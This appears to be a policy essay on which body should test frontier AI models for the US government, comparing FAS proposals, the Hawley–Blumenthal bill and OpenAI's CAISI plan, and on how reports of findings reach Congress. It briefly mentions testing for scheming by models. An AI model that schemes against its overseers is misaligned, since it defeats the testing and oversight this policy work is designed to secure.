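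In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the head of the NSA both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the government's evaluations, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. These centers have the same legal status as the national laboratories and already work for the Defense Department.

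Liu chose the centers partly because they don't depend on developers' money. The laboratories would struggle to meet that condition while they accept developers' credits for the Genesis Mission, though they could perhaps set up a testing unit that took no gifts. The centers have a different weakness, because the Defense Department pays for most of their work and may not welcome correction.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new contractor-run laboratory for the Commerce Department. The laboratory could recruit experts more easily than a normal agency and would not design weapons. But it would take years to acquire the secure computers and cleared staff that Los Alamos already has.

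Congress could give a recipient rights that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. The two most detailed plans differ over who should get these rights and how strong they should be. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would let the energy secretary demand a developer's weights and records. Its program would look for scheming by models and damage to civil liberties as well as weapons risks, using outside assessors where feasible.

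OpenAI would prefer CAISI as the recipient. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to establish CAISI in law, give it access to classified computers and make other agencies lend it experts. The most capable models would have to undergo CAISI's tests before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

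A developer has an interest in a tester that can't block its products, and the deadline rule would reward anyone who kept CAISI short of staff. But OpenAI's plan does more than the June order to address the danger from insiders, because independent assessors approved by CAISI would regularly examine how developers use their strongest models internally, whether or not they planned to release them. Neither the plan nor the order would require a laboratory to host every model.

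Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Congress would receive a summary of test results in the energy secretary's plan for permanent oversight, with an update every year. Annual reports are frequent enough for writing laws but far too slow for overseeing a 30-day test. The secretary would also write them, so an administration that wanted to hide a finding could leave it out.

Inspectors general have a better arrangement. When one reports an especially serious problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not withhold it. A testing unit at Livermore or Los Alamos could have the same duty. If it reported a grave danger on the 10th day, Congress would know by the 17th, while the developer was still holding the model back from its partners.

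The secretary could still replace the head of such a unit, so the law would need to give that person a fixed term and a separate budget. Congress would also need someone to assess the quality of the report. Its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, is a natural candidate because the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. The auditors would need security clearances, technical training and a login to the model.
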